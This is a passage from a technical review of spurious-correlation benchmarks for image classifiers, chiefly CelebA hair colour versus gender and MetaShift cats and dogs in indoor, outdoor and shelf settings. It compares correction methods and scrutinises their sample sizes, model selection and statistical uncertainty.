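Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that HSFM raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 30.6% with standard training to 89.2%, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.6%. Three other methods that use gender labels only to choose settings scored between 81.1% and 85.8% on the worst group. Group DRO, last-layer retraining and a third method, which use those labels more directly, scored between 88.3% and 89.3%. With 180 blond men in the test set, those scores are indistinguishable from HSFM's.

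Some of these scores probably come from different training sets. The group DRO result, 88.9% on the worst group and 92.9% on average, is the one Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019 for the original proportions. The standard-training baseline also looks more like training on the original data. Sagawa and colleagues got 37.8% on the worst group and 95.8% on average on the original data with a strong penalty. LaBonte and colleagues reached 74.1% on the worst group with class balancing, although they used a newer network. The gain from 30.6% to 89.2% may therefore come partly from balancing the classes.

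### CelebA* and its two rare groups

In stronger versions, non-blond women must also be rare. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a training set subsampled to a correlation of 0.95 and a test set left in its original proportions.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues strengthened the link further in a version they call CelebA*. It has 5,000 training images in each majority group and 100 in each minority group. The validation and test sets have 100 images per group.

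| | Original | Class-balanced | CelebA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 5,000 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,841 | 5,000 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 100 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,426 | 100 |
| All training images | 162,770 | 48,534 | 10,200 |
| Counterexamples | 73,016 | 13,813 | 200 |
| Share who are blond | 14.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation strength | 55.1% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
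| Attribute-only accuracy | 85.1% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| Odds ratio | 15 | 16 | 2,500 |
| Blond men in the test set | 180 | 180 | 100 |

They say they subsampled CelebA to get two minority groups, as in Waterbirds, instead of one, and to avoid the computation needed to process the full dataset with CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. They also used CelebA* to generate pictures of what their method changes, and the stronger correlation made the changes easier to see.

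On CelebA*, only the last layer was trained, on top of fixed CLIP image features. Standard training scored 50.0% on the worst group and 74.5% on average, while HSFM scored 81.0% and 89.8%. A classifier that used only gender would score 0% and 50%, so the standard classifier was also using hair colour. With 100 images per group, the standard errors of the two worst-group scores are about 5 and 4 points, much less than HSFM's 31-point gain.

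Some of that gain may come from extra data. HSFM learns from the validation images with the highest loss, while standard training doesn't learn from any validation images. The balanced validation set contains 200 counterexamples, as many as the training set. Retraining the last layer on the same 400 validation images would be a fairer comparison, but the CelebA* results include only standard training and HSFM.

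The 50.0% can't be attributed to the stronger correlation alone, because CelebA* also has balanced classes, 93% fewer blond men and 94% fewer images overall than the original data, and the network is different. The baseline did better on CelebA* than the ResNet-50 baseline did on CelebA (50.0% compared with 30.6%), despite the much stronger shortcut.

### Training on 800 faces

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender made the data much scarcer to imitate fields such as medicine, where there are few images and no balanced set to check against. Each version of their dataset, CelebA Blond, has 1,000 images for training and validation together. Both minority groups are rare in the symmetric version, while only blond men are rare in the asymmetric version.

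| Group | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, validation | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 392 | 98 | 392 | 98 |
| Non-blond men | 392 | 98 | 200 | 50 |
| Blond men | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-blond women | 8 | 2 | 200 | 50 |

The symmetric version resembles a smaller CelebA*, with an attribute-only accuracy of 98% and an odds ratio of about 2,400. The asymmetric version is more like the class-balanced set, with an attribute-only accuracy of 74% and an odds ratio of 49. The test set has 20,260 images, including 165 of blond men.

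(Taken literally, the paper's definitions make 98% of the blond people in the symmetric version men, which would reverse the natural link. The table assumes the natural direction, because the scores only make sense that way. Every worst-group score on CelebA Blond is a whole number of correct answers out of 165, so blond men were always the worst group, which would be very odd if they were also one of the largest groups in training.)

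Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random starting values on each version and kept the weights from the epoch with the best average accuracy on the validation set. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on the test set they classified 38.2% and 40.6% of the blond men correctly.

The symmetric network did not rely on gender alone. Its accuracy averaged over the four test groups was 72.7%, while gender alone would give 50%. It classified 92% of the validation images correctly, while a perfect gender rule would have reached 98%. Gender is evidently difficult to learn from 800 small photographs. Delzer and Bender also trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, with the same group sizes but the opacity of an added watermark as the confounder. Those networks' worst-group accuracies were 7.3% and 1.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the task is different,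 but the results fit the idea that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract.

### Five attempts at correction

Delzer and Bender then tried to correct each network with five methods. Two were last-layer retraining and group DRO, which they applied to the already trained network. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC estimates a direction v in the network's features that corresponds to gender. It replaces each feature vector a with a − v(v·a) + v(v·z), where v has length one and z is a reference average. Every image then has the same gender component, and the later layers can be trained further.
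- RR-ClArC leaves the features alone but adds a penalty to the loss when moving along v would change the network's output.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the hair colour is still the same, the altered picture joins the training set with its old label.

| Method | Symmetric, worst group | Symmetric, group average | Asymmetric, worst group | Asymmetric, group average |
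|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 38.2% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 76.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 35.8% | 73.1% | 41.8% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 39.4% | 73.0% | 43.0% | 77.2% |
| P-ClArC | 38.8% | 74.4% | 55.8% | 77.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 55.8% | 74.5% | 66.1% | 78.6% |
| CFKD | 52.1% | 79.1% | 67.9% | 87.2% |

The two methods that reach almost 90% on the original data barely helped here. Last-layer retraining had only eight images per group, all taken from the training set, and the network already classified them perfectly, so there was almost no loss to reduce. In the successful experiments on the original data, the retraining set had about 91 blond men that the network had not been trained on. Group DRO had the same problem, because it started from a network that had memorised its training images. These results are therefore better evidence about a shortage of counterexamples than about the methods.

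P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points on the asymmetric version but by less than one point on the symmetric version. This may be because it estimates the gender direction within a single hair colour. In the asymmetric version it can compare 200 non-blond men with 200 non-blond women, but in the symmetric version one gender always has only eight people, whichever hair colour is used.

CFKD had the best group average on both versions, but it also had the most help, from a teacher network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. CFKD and RR-ClArC are too close to rank on the worst group, where they differ by six blond men on the symmetric version and three on the asymmetric one.

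All the methods except CFKD used CelebA's gender labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering maps of the image regions that affected the network's decisions. On CelebA Blond the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. They suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample, which would mean that subsampling accidentally created a second shortcut.

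### Choosing a model with two blond men

Researchers usually choose a correction method's settings, such as which layer to change and how long to train, by accuracy on the validation set. Plain average accuracy on a biased validation set favours models that use the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender used the average of the four group accuracies for every method except CFKD. This stops the majority groups from dominating the score, but a quarter of the score then depends on the only two blond men in the validation set.

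Accuracy on two blond men can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Classifying one more of them correctly raises the average of the group accuracies by 12.5 points, as much as classifying 49 more blond women correctly. A poor model that recognises 40% of blond men in general has a 16% chance of getting both right, while a much better one that recognises 70% has a 51% chance of missing at least one.

Trying many settings makes this worse. P-ClArC alone had 13 possible layers, two classes from which to estimate the gender direction and two ways of estimating it, which gives 52 combinations before any other choice. If 20 poor models with 40% accuracy made independent errors, the chance that at least one classified both men correctly would be 97%. Real models make similar errors on the same two faces, which lowers that figure, but then the choice depends heavily on which two men are in the validation set.

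Delzer and Bender saw this happen on the asymmetric version, where P-ClArC had its best validation score when it changed the first layer but its best test score when it changed the sixth. Selecting by validation score therefore gave them a worse model, and validation scores were generally too high across their datasets. On simple drawings of coloured squares, the validation and test sets agreed on the best layer, possibly because two examples can represent a group of nearly identical drawings but not the variety of blond men.

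Group DRO and last-layer retraining have few settings, so there was less chance of a lucky choice. CFKD avoided the problem by using a different criterion, the share of altered pictures for which the teacher agreed that the hair colour had changed. The published ranking therefore depends on how Delzer and Bender could choose a model for each method, as well as on how well the methods work.

The number of rare images matters more here than their share. Blond men make up 1% of the CelebA Blond validation sets and 0.9% of CelebA's original validation set, but the original has 182 such images. Measuring accuracy on blond men with a standard error of about 5 points requires around 100 images of them, or 10,000 validation images if they make up 1% of the data. Anyone with 100 spare images of blond men could also use some of them to retrain the last layer.

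### Varying only the correlation

None of these versions isolates the effect of correlation strength. That would require a dose-response curve, which plots worst-group accuracy against correlation strength while everything else stays the same where possible, including the class balance, network, number of training steps, model selection rule and test images. The training set size and the number of counterexamples cannot both stay the same as the correlation changes.

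Two series of training sets would avoid this problem, and CelebA has enough images for both. The first would hold the total at 5,548, starting with 1,387 images per group and ending, at a correlation strength of 98%, with about 55 in each minority group. The second would hold each minority group at 100 and increase each majority group from 100 to 4,900, so its last training set would be almost identical to CelebA*. If accuracy fell only in the first series, the likely cause would be the shortage of counterexamples. A fall in the second would suggest that the correlation itself lowers accuracy. Each training set would need to be drawn at random several times, since one sample of 55 blond men can differ a lot from another.

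In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) made an early attempt at weakening the correlation, but compared only two levels. They trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious attribute, and tested whether the networks could recognise images that belong to neither class, such as bald men or pictures without faces. Subsampling reduced the correlation from about 0.8 to 0.7, and they went no lower because too few training images would have remained. A detector set to accept 95% of ordinary images wrongly accepted 71.3% of the bald men at the higher correlation and 70.2% at the lower one. For the three other kinds of image, the rate fell by between 0.2 and 3.4 points. All the changes were in the expected direction, but none was larger than the variation between training runs.

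Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, drew a fuller curve, though not of accuracy. They trained networks at several correlations between blond hair and the "Male" label, keeping the size of the training set constant. For each test image they made two maps, one of the regions that affected the network's answer about blond hair and one for its answer about gender. After scaling each map to sum to one, they measured the overlap as

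⟨M₁, M₂⟩ ÷ ‖(M₁ + M₂)/2‖²,

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no region. They ran the same experiment with wavy hair.

As the correlation weakened, the overlap with gender fell steadily for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled attribute links blond hair to gender, and that rebalancing the data might therefore not easily remove the bias. That attribute could be hair length. *DDB* (2025) points out that blond hair in CelebA also tends to be long and wavy, and its method generates pictures of people with short, straight blond hair to weaken both links.

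However, Sagawa and colleagues found that rebalancing by gender with group upsampling raises worst-group accuracy. The maps show only which parts of an image a network uses, so a network could use the same parts of the face while giving gender much less weight.

The curve also leaves out the hardest versions, because it covers only correlation coefficients from −0.1 to −0.5. A coefficient of 0 means no link between hair colour and gender, and −1 means that every blond person is a woman and every other person a man. The original training set has a coefficient of −0.31, the class-balanced version −0.48 and CelebA* −0.96. On Waterbirds, where Serianni and colleagues did measure accuracy, the worst-group score fell from 81% to 21% as the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%.

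## MetaShift cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes mixed in chosen proportions

Having photographs already sorted by setting makes it easier to test a classifier at several correlation strengths. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorted more than 100,000 everyday photographs this way and used some of them for a cat-and-dog test. The training set always has 1,700 images, and only the mixture of indoor and outdoor scenes changes. Most of the training cats are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors, so a classifier can use the setting as a shortcut to infer the animal.

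### From object tags to subsets

The photographs come from Visual Genome, a public collection that lists the objects in each picture. Liang and Zou used a cleaned version with 113,018 images and 1,702 kinds of object. For each class, such as "cat", they gathered every image with that tag and made a subset for every other tag that appeared with it, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence". They dropped subsets below a minimum size, for example 25 images. The tags also cover 37 general contexts, such as indoors or snow, and 114 attributes, such as colour or material.

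MetaShift has 12,868 subsets in 410 classes. The average class has about 31 subsets, the average subset has about 200 images, and the average photograph belongs to roughly 23 subsets. For example, a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn is in both "dog with frisbee" and "dog with grass". Anyone who trains on one of these subsets and tests on the other must first remove the shared photographs from the training set.

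### How far apart are two subsets?

Liang and Zou measure the similarity of two subsets X and Y of the same class by their overlap coefficient:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|).

Suppose 40 cat photographs show a faucet, 100 show a sink and 36 show both. The overlap is 36/40, or 0.9, because the formula divides by the size of the smaller subset. A small subset that lies entirely inside a larger one therefore scores 1. Each class then has a graph whose nodes are the subsets and whose edges are weighted by overlap. Liang and Zou delete weak edges, for example those with weights below 0.1.

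Overlap can't rank pairs of subsets that have no images in common, since they all score zero. Spectral embedding solves this by giving each subset i a position X_i that makes

Σ A_ij ‖X_i − X_j‖²

as small as possible, where A_ij is the weight of the edge between subsets i and j. Heavy edges pull subsets together. To stop every subset from landing on the same point, the method requires the positions to average zero and to have a fixed spread in each dimension. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from the edge weights. The distance between two subsets is then the ordinary straight-line distance between their positions.

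For example, if three cat subsets have an overlap of 0.9 between faucets and sinks, 0.1 between sinks and windows, and none between faucets and windows, their positions in one dimension are 0.44 for faucets, 0.37 for sinks and −0.82 for windows. The faucet subset is therefore 0.07 from the sink subset and 1.26 from the window subset, although it shares no photographs with the window subset.

This distance depends on which objects appear together, not on how different the pictures look to a neural network. It is most useful for choosing how far a test setting is from the training settings, as in MetaShift's test on shelf images. The indoor and outdoor test doesn't need it, because its designer changes only how often each group appears.

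### From 204 counterexamples to 17

The majority groups in this test are indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and the minority groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Liang and Zou set p, the two minority groups' combined share of the training images, to 12%, 6% or 1%. The test set has 576 images, 144 from each of the four groups.

They trained a ResNet-18 with standard training, group DRO and three methods that try to make a network's features independent of the "domain", or source, of each image:

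- IRM penalises features for which the best last layer differs between domains.
- CORAL penalises differences between domains in the features' means and covariances.
- CDANN trains the features against a second network that tries to identify the domain.

| | p = 12% | p = 6% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples in training | 204 | 102 | 17 |
| Correlation strength | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Standard training, worst group | 71.5% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
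| Standard training, average | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| Best method on the worst group | CDANN | IRM and group DRO | CDANN |
| Its worst-group accuracy | 75.0% | 71.5% | 62.5% |
| Its average accuracy | 83.6% | 83.0% and 81.8% | 77.4% |

A classifier that used only the setting would score 50% on average and zero on the worst group. Even with only 17 counterexamples, the network was therefore also using the animal.

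Reducing the number of counterexamples from 204 to 102 made little difference. Three methods got worse and two got better, and standard training lost only two correct answers. Reducing the number to 17 lowered every method's worst-group accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points.

The differences between methods are much less certain. Each group has 144 test images, so the standard error of a score near 60% is about four points. The best method classified five more images correctly than standard training at p = 12%, two more at 6% and nine more at 1%. At each p, the standard deviation across the five methods was smaller than the standard error of a single score, so equally good methods could easily have produced these rankings. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests, because all the methods were tested on the same images, but picking the best of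 five scores exaggerates the gain.

Each worst-group score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 144 (56.2%, for instance, is 81), which suggests that each came from a single training run. If so, random choices made in training also affected the scores by an unknown amount.

Liang and Zou write that the other methods "typically outperform" standard training on the worst group. In their table, those methods scored higher in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. The evidence is better in a version with eight more animal classes, such as bears and zebras, where the cat and dog groups still determined the worst-group score. At p = 1%, standard training scored 33.9% on the worst group, compared with 52.0% for group DRO and 56.7% for CDANN. The 23-point gap between standard training and CDANN is too large to come from the choice of test photographs, though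 a second training run would make it more convincing.

The MetaShift paper also repeats the two-class test on COCO, another collection of tagged photographs, using 3,000 training images. With 1% counterexamples, standard training scored 45.2% on the worst group and CORAL scored 56.5%, but with 7%, standard training beat all four alternatives. The two tests may not be fully independent, because Visual Genome took its photographs from COCO and some could appear in both.

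### The baseline already had some help

In an appendix, Liang and Zou explain that their code for standard training "implicitly up-samples minority domains during training", so their baseline did not train on the exact proportions they had chosen. The code came from DomainBed, a public library for comparing training methods, and they kept this behaviour for consistency.

The effect of this upsampling depends on what the code treated as a domain. If the two domains were the majority and minority collections and the code drew from them equally, half of the images in every training step would be counterexamples, whatever the value of p. Each counterexample would be drawn about 7 times as often as each majority image at p = 12%, and 99 times as often at p = 1%. If the domains were indoors and outdoors, which are about the same size, upsampling would change almost nothing. The phrase "minority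 domains" fits the first reading better.

On that reading, the baseline is close to group upsampling, which achieved most of group DRO's improvement on CelebA, so it isn't surprising that the other methods barely beat it. Lowering p would also reduce the variety of counterexamples but not their total weight in training. The drop to 56.2% would then reflect how poorly a network generalises from 17 photographs repeated many times, rather than how strongly it tends to rely on the setting. Without the upsampling, standard training might well have scored lower.

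There is also no result for a balanced training set (p = 50%) of 1,700 images. Some cats and dogs are partly hidden or far from the camera, and a classifier would misclassify some of them however it was trained. Without the balanced result, we can't tell how much of the 28.5% error rate at p = 12% comes from these pictures rather than from the shortcut.

### Which photographs weaken the shortcut?

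Liang and Zou also trained a network on 50 images from each of 26 cat and dog subsets. After every update, they measured the change in its loss on many subsets of held-out images. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each training subset had helped or hurt each of the others.

Indoor cats and indoor dogs conflicted strongly, so training on one group increased the loss on the other. This would be expected if the network was using the indoor setting to tell cats from dogs, since training on indoor cats would strengthen the link between indoor scenes and cats, while training on indoor dogs would weaken it.

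Conflict between training images may be useful. Performance on dogs pictured with other animals, mostly outdoors, improved more from training on indoor dogs with sheets than on outdoor dogs with trucks. Liang and Zou suggest that conflicting images force a network to learn features that work in new settings. But the truck photographs are a questionable comparison, because training on them conflicted with every other dog subset.

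Cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees had little effect on the other subsets. When Liang and Zou left both out of training, the network still classified 98.1% of the faucet cats and 96.6% of the frisbee dogs correctly. They conclude that these subsets are too easy for the network to learn much from them. Both also follow the usual pattern of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, so the network could have classified many of these images correctly from the background.

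### Wrong tags matter more when counterexamples are rare

Visual Genome's tags are sometimes wrong or incomplete. Liang and Zou argue that this doesn't invalidate the method and even makes the tests more realistic, since someone collecting indoor dog photographs would probably include a few outdoor ones by mistake.

That is reasonable at p = 12%, but less so at 1%. If 1% of the 1,683 majority images had the wrong setting label, the training set would contain another 17 counterexamples, doubling the intended number. Errors in the test set can push scores either way. An indoor cat tagged as outdoor is an easy picture in a difficult group, so it tends to raise the worst-group score, while a dog labelled as a cat lowers it. Checking all 576 test photographs by hand would be worthwhile before comparing methods whose results differ on only a few of them.

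### A milder mixture in SubpopBench

Many later papers use a different version of the cat-and-dog test, from SubpopBench, the benchmark suite that Yang and colleagues released with *Change is Hard*. This version has 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images. They generated it using the "unmixed" option in Liang and Zou's code.

Yang and colleagues give the sizes of only the largest group (789 images) and the smallest (196, or 8.6%), but the other two can be estimated from their measures of imbalance. The shares of the two classes differ by 0.13 and those of the two settings by 0.14, which is possible only if the groups of 789 and 196 show the same animal. The association between animal and setting (a Cramér's V of 0.41) then gives the remaining sizes to within a few images.

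| | Usual setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| First animal | 789 | 196 |
| Second animal | 780 to 788 | 503 to 511 |

It is unclear from the published figures which animal is which. The setting predicts the label in about 69% of the training images, compared with 88% to 99% in Liang and Zou's experiment. There are about 700 counterexamples, more than three times as many as at p = 12%. The odds ratio is about 6. It is 15 for CelebA in its original proportions and, if the two minority groups are equal in size, about 54 at p = 12%.

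For each method, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best combination three times. When group labels were available, they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best each method could do, so these scores are optimistic. Without group labels, they chose by validation accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

| Method | Average, with labels | Worst group, with labels | Worst group, without labels |
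|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.3% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 85.6% | 83.1% |
| Resampling | 91.2% | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| MMD | 89.4% | 85.9% | not tested |
| Last-layer retraining | 88.4% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| ReWeightCRT | 91.2% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Mixup | 91.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| LfF | 80.2% | 73.1% | 72.3% |

MMD penalises differences between the features of different groups, much like CORAL. ReWeightCRT also retrains the last layer, giving more weight to rare groups, or to rare classes if the groups are unknown. Mixup trains on blends of two images. LfF trains one network to rely on easy patterns and a second with more weight on the images the first gets wrong.

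The number of test images in the worst group is not given, but several methods scored exactly 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6% in all three runs, which match 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65. In a group of about that size, one image changes the score by 1.5 points, and the standard error near 85% is more than four points. With group labels, all the methods except LfF scored between 81.0% and 85.9%, a difference of about three images.

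The result for LfF is large enough to take seriously. The method assumes that a network learns the shortcut first and makes most of its early mistakes on counterexamples. When the setting predicts the animal correctly only 69% of the time, that assumption may fail, and the second network would then concentrate on pictures that are difficult for other reasons. LfF's average accuracy was also about 11 points below standard training, so it did not just trade accuracy on the common groups for accuracy on the rare ones.

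On MetaShift, choosing a model by its average validation accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by only 1.9 points relative to the best possible choice, compared with 18.6 points on CelebA. This method usually works poorly when a shortcut is strong, but in the SubpopBench version of MetaShift, a model that is good on average is usually also good on the rare groups.

### Results from 2025 on the SubpopBench version

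*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used the same data and a more heavily tuned form of standard training, which ran longer and used more random cropping and flipping. The resulting model scored 80.0% on the worst group and 93.2% on average.

They then kept the feature extractor and replaced the last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each one has a "prototype" for every class, which is a point in the space of features. It gives class y a probability proportional to

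exp(−D(f(x), p_y)),

where D measures the distance between the image's features f(x) and the prototype p_y. The 15 classifiers vote by averaging their probabilities. To make them disagree usefully, each trains on a different random sample of validation images, and a penalty discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions.

Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy to 83.6%, equivalent to classifying two or three more photographs correctly. With group labels on the validation images, each sample could contain equal numbers from all four groups, and worst-group accuracy reached 91.7%. That is nearly 12 points above standard training of the same network and about twice the standard error of the difference, which makes it the clearest improvement on this version. The comparison somewhat favours the new classifiers, because they learn from validation images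 that standard training doesn't use. If the validation set has the same proportions as the training set, those images include about 30 from the rarest group.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that its method also beats last-layer retraining on this version when both use the same features and the same number of group labels. The features came from 100 epochs of standard training without early stopping or tuning, so the result can't be added directly to the SubpopBench ranking. The MetaShift scores in *HSFM* aren't comparable either, because they come from the shelf test.

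### No counterexamples at all

*A^2* (2026) uses the most extreme mixture, in which every training cat is indoors and every training dog is outdoors. The test set reverses this, so a classifier that used only the setting would score 0%, compared with 50% on Liang and Zou's balanced test. The paper classifies the images using DINOv2, a family of networks that learned general-purpose image features without human labels.

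| DINOv2 network | Parameters | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 59.8% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 78.6% | 76.8% |

The setting predicted the training labels as well as the animal did, but the larger networks mostly classified by animal, probably because their earlier training had made animals easy to recognise. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract, though here that tendency helps with the intended task.

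The amount of background also affects accuracy. With the smallest network, using only the centre of each picture raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 61.3%, while random crops lowered it to 40.6%. Last-layer retraining scored 54.5%, no better than the unmodified network, as expected if its retraining images also followed the link without exception. Adding the paper's method, which uses the network's attention to choose where to crop, raised that score to 67.7%.

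## MetaShift cats and dogs tested in a setting missing from training

MetaShift is also the name of a cat-and-dog test in which every test photograph shows an animal with a shelf, a setting missing from training. In the version most papers now use, the training cats are on sofas and beds, and the training dogs are with benches and bikes. A classifier can therefore tell the training cats from the training dogs by whether the picture looks like the inside of a home.

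The indoor and outdoor test removes its shortcut by balancing the groups. This test replaces the background, so the training and test sets share no groups. Accuracy can fall because the classifier relied on the furniture or because photographs with shelves are unfamiliar, and the test measures both effects together.

### The same 129 dogs after four kinds of training

In the original experiment, Liang and Zou tested networks on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. Each training set had 400 images, with cats from the sofa and bed photographs, and only the settings of the training dogs changed. The distances below show how far each pair of dog settings is from the shelf dogs, based on how often objects appear together in the photographs.

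| Settings of the training dogs | Distance from the test dogs | Accuracy of standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

At the largest distance, IRM scored 34.1%, CDANN 32.6%, CORAL 30.2% and group DRO 26.4%. All four beat standard training, but even IRM classified only 13 more dogs correctly than standard training did, and each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. At the smallest distance, standard training did best.

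The test set contained no cats, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would have scored 100%. If the shelf photographs were merely unfamiliar, the network might have guessed evenly and been right half the time. After training with boats and surfboards, it instead labelled 98 of the 129 dogs "cat", so something in the photographs was pushing it towards the wrong answer.

The network most likely learned that an indoor scene was a reliable sign of a cat, because the training dogs were on boats and surfboards. It classified most of the same test dogs correctly when trained on an equal number of dogs with cabinets and beds, so a general preference for "cat" can't explain the result.

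### What the missing cats would have shown

A test with only dogs can't show whether a classifier that scores 24.0% has learned anything about the animals. A classifier could get that score by ignoring the animal and answering "cat" for 76% of all shelf photographs. It would then classify 76% of the cats correctly, for an average of 50% across the two animals. Another classifier could have the same score on dogs but recognise 98% of the cats, for an average of 61%, because it has learned something about the animals.

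The high score at the smallest distance is ambiguous too. Cabinets resemble shelves, and in that training set only the dogs came from the cabinet photographs. The background may therefore have pushed the network towards "dog", which was always the right answer. If so, increasing the distance changed which animal the shortcut favoured as well as making the shortcut stronger.

The same problem affects comparisons between methods, because anything that makes a network answer "dog" more often raises its score, even if the network gets no better at telling dogs from cats.

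Liang and Zou ran three similar experiments, each again testing only one class. Standard training became less accurate with distance in all of them, but by very different amounts. Accuracy was still 72.9% at a distance of 1.44 for horses in barns (with elephants as the other class), but only 27.6% at 1.31 for cups with coffee (with bowls as the other class). One reason may be that the distance compares only the tested class's training and test images, while the strength of the shortcut also depends on whether the test background resembles the other class's training backgrounds. For example, at the same cat-and-dog distance of 1.43, the shortcut would differ in strength if the training cats had been outdoors.

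### Adding cats on shelves

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), including Liang and Zou, repeated the experiment with 306 dogs and 235 cats on shelves. A ResNet-50 with standard training had worst-group accuracies of 80.1%, 68.4%, 52.1% and 33.2% at the four distances. The test now included both animals, so a model that always gave the same answer would have had a worst-group accuracy of zero.

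Their own method, LISA, trains on blends of two images. On MetaShift, it blends only images of the same animal in different settings, such as a cat on a sofa with a cat on a bed. It improved worst-group accuracy by 1.2 to 4.3 points, with the largest gain at the largest distance. A small gain makes sense because these blends can make a network less dependent on one piece of furniture, but they never show an animal in a setting missing from that animal's training images.

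The later standard version keeps the bench and bike dogs, at a distance of 1.12, and uses many more training images. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, provided the set-up that DDB, HSFM and SAGE follow. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists these counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
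|---|---|---|---|
| Cats on sofas | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats on beds | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with benches | 145 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with bikes | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with shelves | 0 | 34 | 201 |
| Dogs with shelves | 0 | 47 | 259 |
| Total | 1,123 | 81 | 460 |

Each training setting appears with only one animal, so the attribute-only accuracy is 100%. Steinmann's survey classifies MetaShift as a soft shortcut, but this version fits the survey's definition of a semi-perfect one.

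Group DRO therefore has no counterexamples to learn from. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it scored 66.0% on the worst group, compared with 62.1% for standard training. Standard training varied by 4.8 points between runs, more than the 3.9-point difference between the methods.

### Which animal does the network get wrong?

The standard version has only two test groups, cats and dogs, so the worst-group accuracy is the lower of their two accuracies. Papers seldom specify which animal it belongs to, but for the baseline in *HSFM* it is dogs. The baseline's worst-group accuracy of 64.1% matches 166 of the 259 dogs and does not match any whole number of the 201 cats. Its average accuracy of 75.65% matches 348 of all 460 photographs, so it classified 182 cats correctly, or 90.5%.

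With standard training, the network is therefore still biased towards "cat" on shelf photographs, as in the original experiment. It missed 36% of the dogs but under 10% of the cats, whereas an unfamiliar setting alone might be expected to lower accuracy on both. Cats make up 54% of the training images, which probably explains only a little of that gap.

### Five ways to break the link

Wu and colleagues' method, DISC, uses a bank of generated pictures of 224 concepts, such as "bed" or "striped". It identifies concepts whose influence on a class varies between clusters of training images, then blends pictures of those concepts into images of the other class, for example beds into images of dogs. When Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the bank, DISC selected "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. This suggests that the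 shortcut involves the general look of a home rather than sofas and beds specifically.

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCGS, a method that starts from the training images a network misclassifies. It keeps the region of each image that caused the error and uses an image generator to redraw the rest with the correct animal.

DDB, introduced in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025), edits photographs more directly. It uses one program to find the animal in a picture and an image generator to replace it with the other animal, leaving the background unchanged. This produces the counterexamples that the training set lacks, such as dogs on beds and cats next to bikes. DDB then discards edits that seem to have failed and retrains the whole network on the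 original and edited images.

HSFM, from the same research group, works as it did on CelebA, adjusting feature vectors to reduce the loss on difficult validation images.

*SAGE* clusters each animal's training images by their CLIP features and trains an image generator to link a new word to each cluster. It then generates extra training images, mostly for the rare clusters, followed by a balanced set of synthetic images for retraining the last layer. Unlike DDB, it doesn't deliberately place one animal in the other's settings.

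| Method | Group labels used | Worst group | Average | Its standard-training baseline: worst, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | none | 73.5% | 75.5% | 62.1%, 72.9% |
| SCGS | none | 75.3% | 79.4% | 62.2%, 73.6% |
| HSFM | validation | 77.2% | 77.4% | 64.1%, 75.7% |
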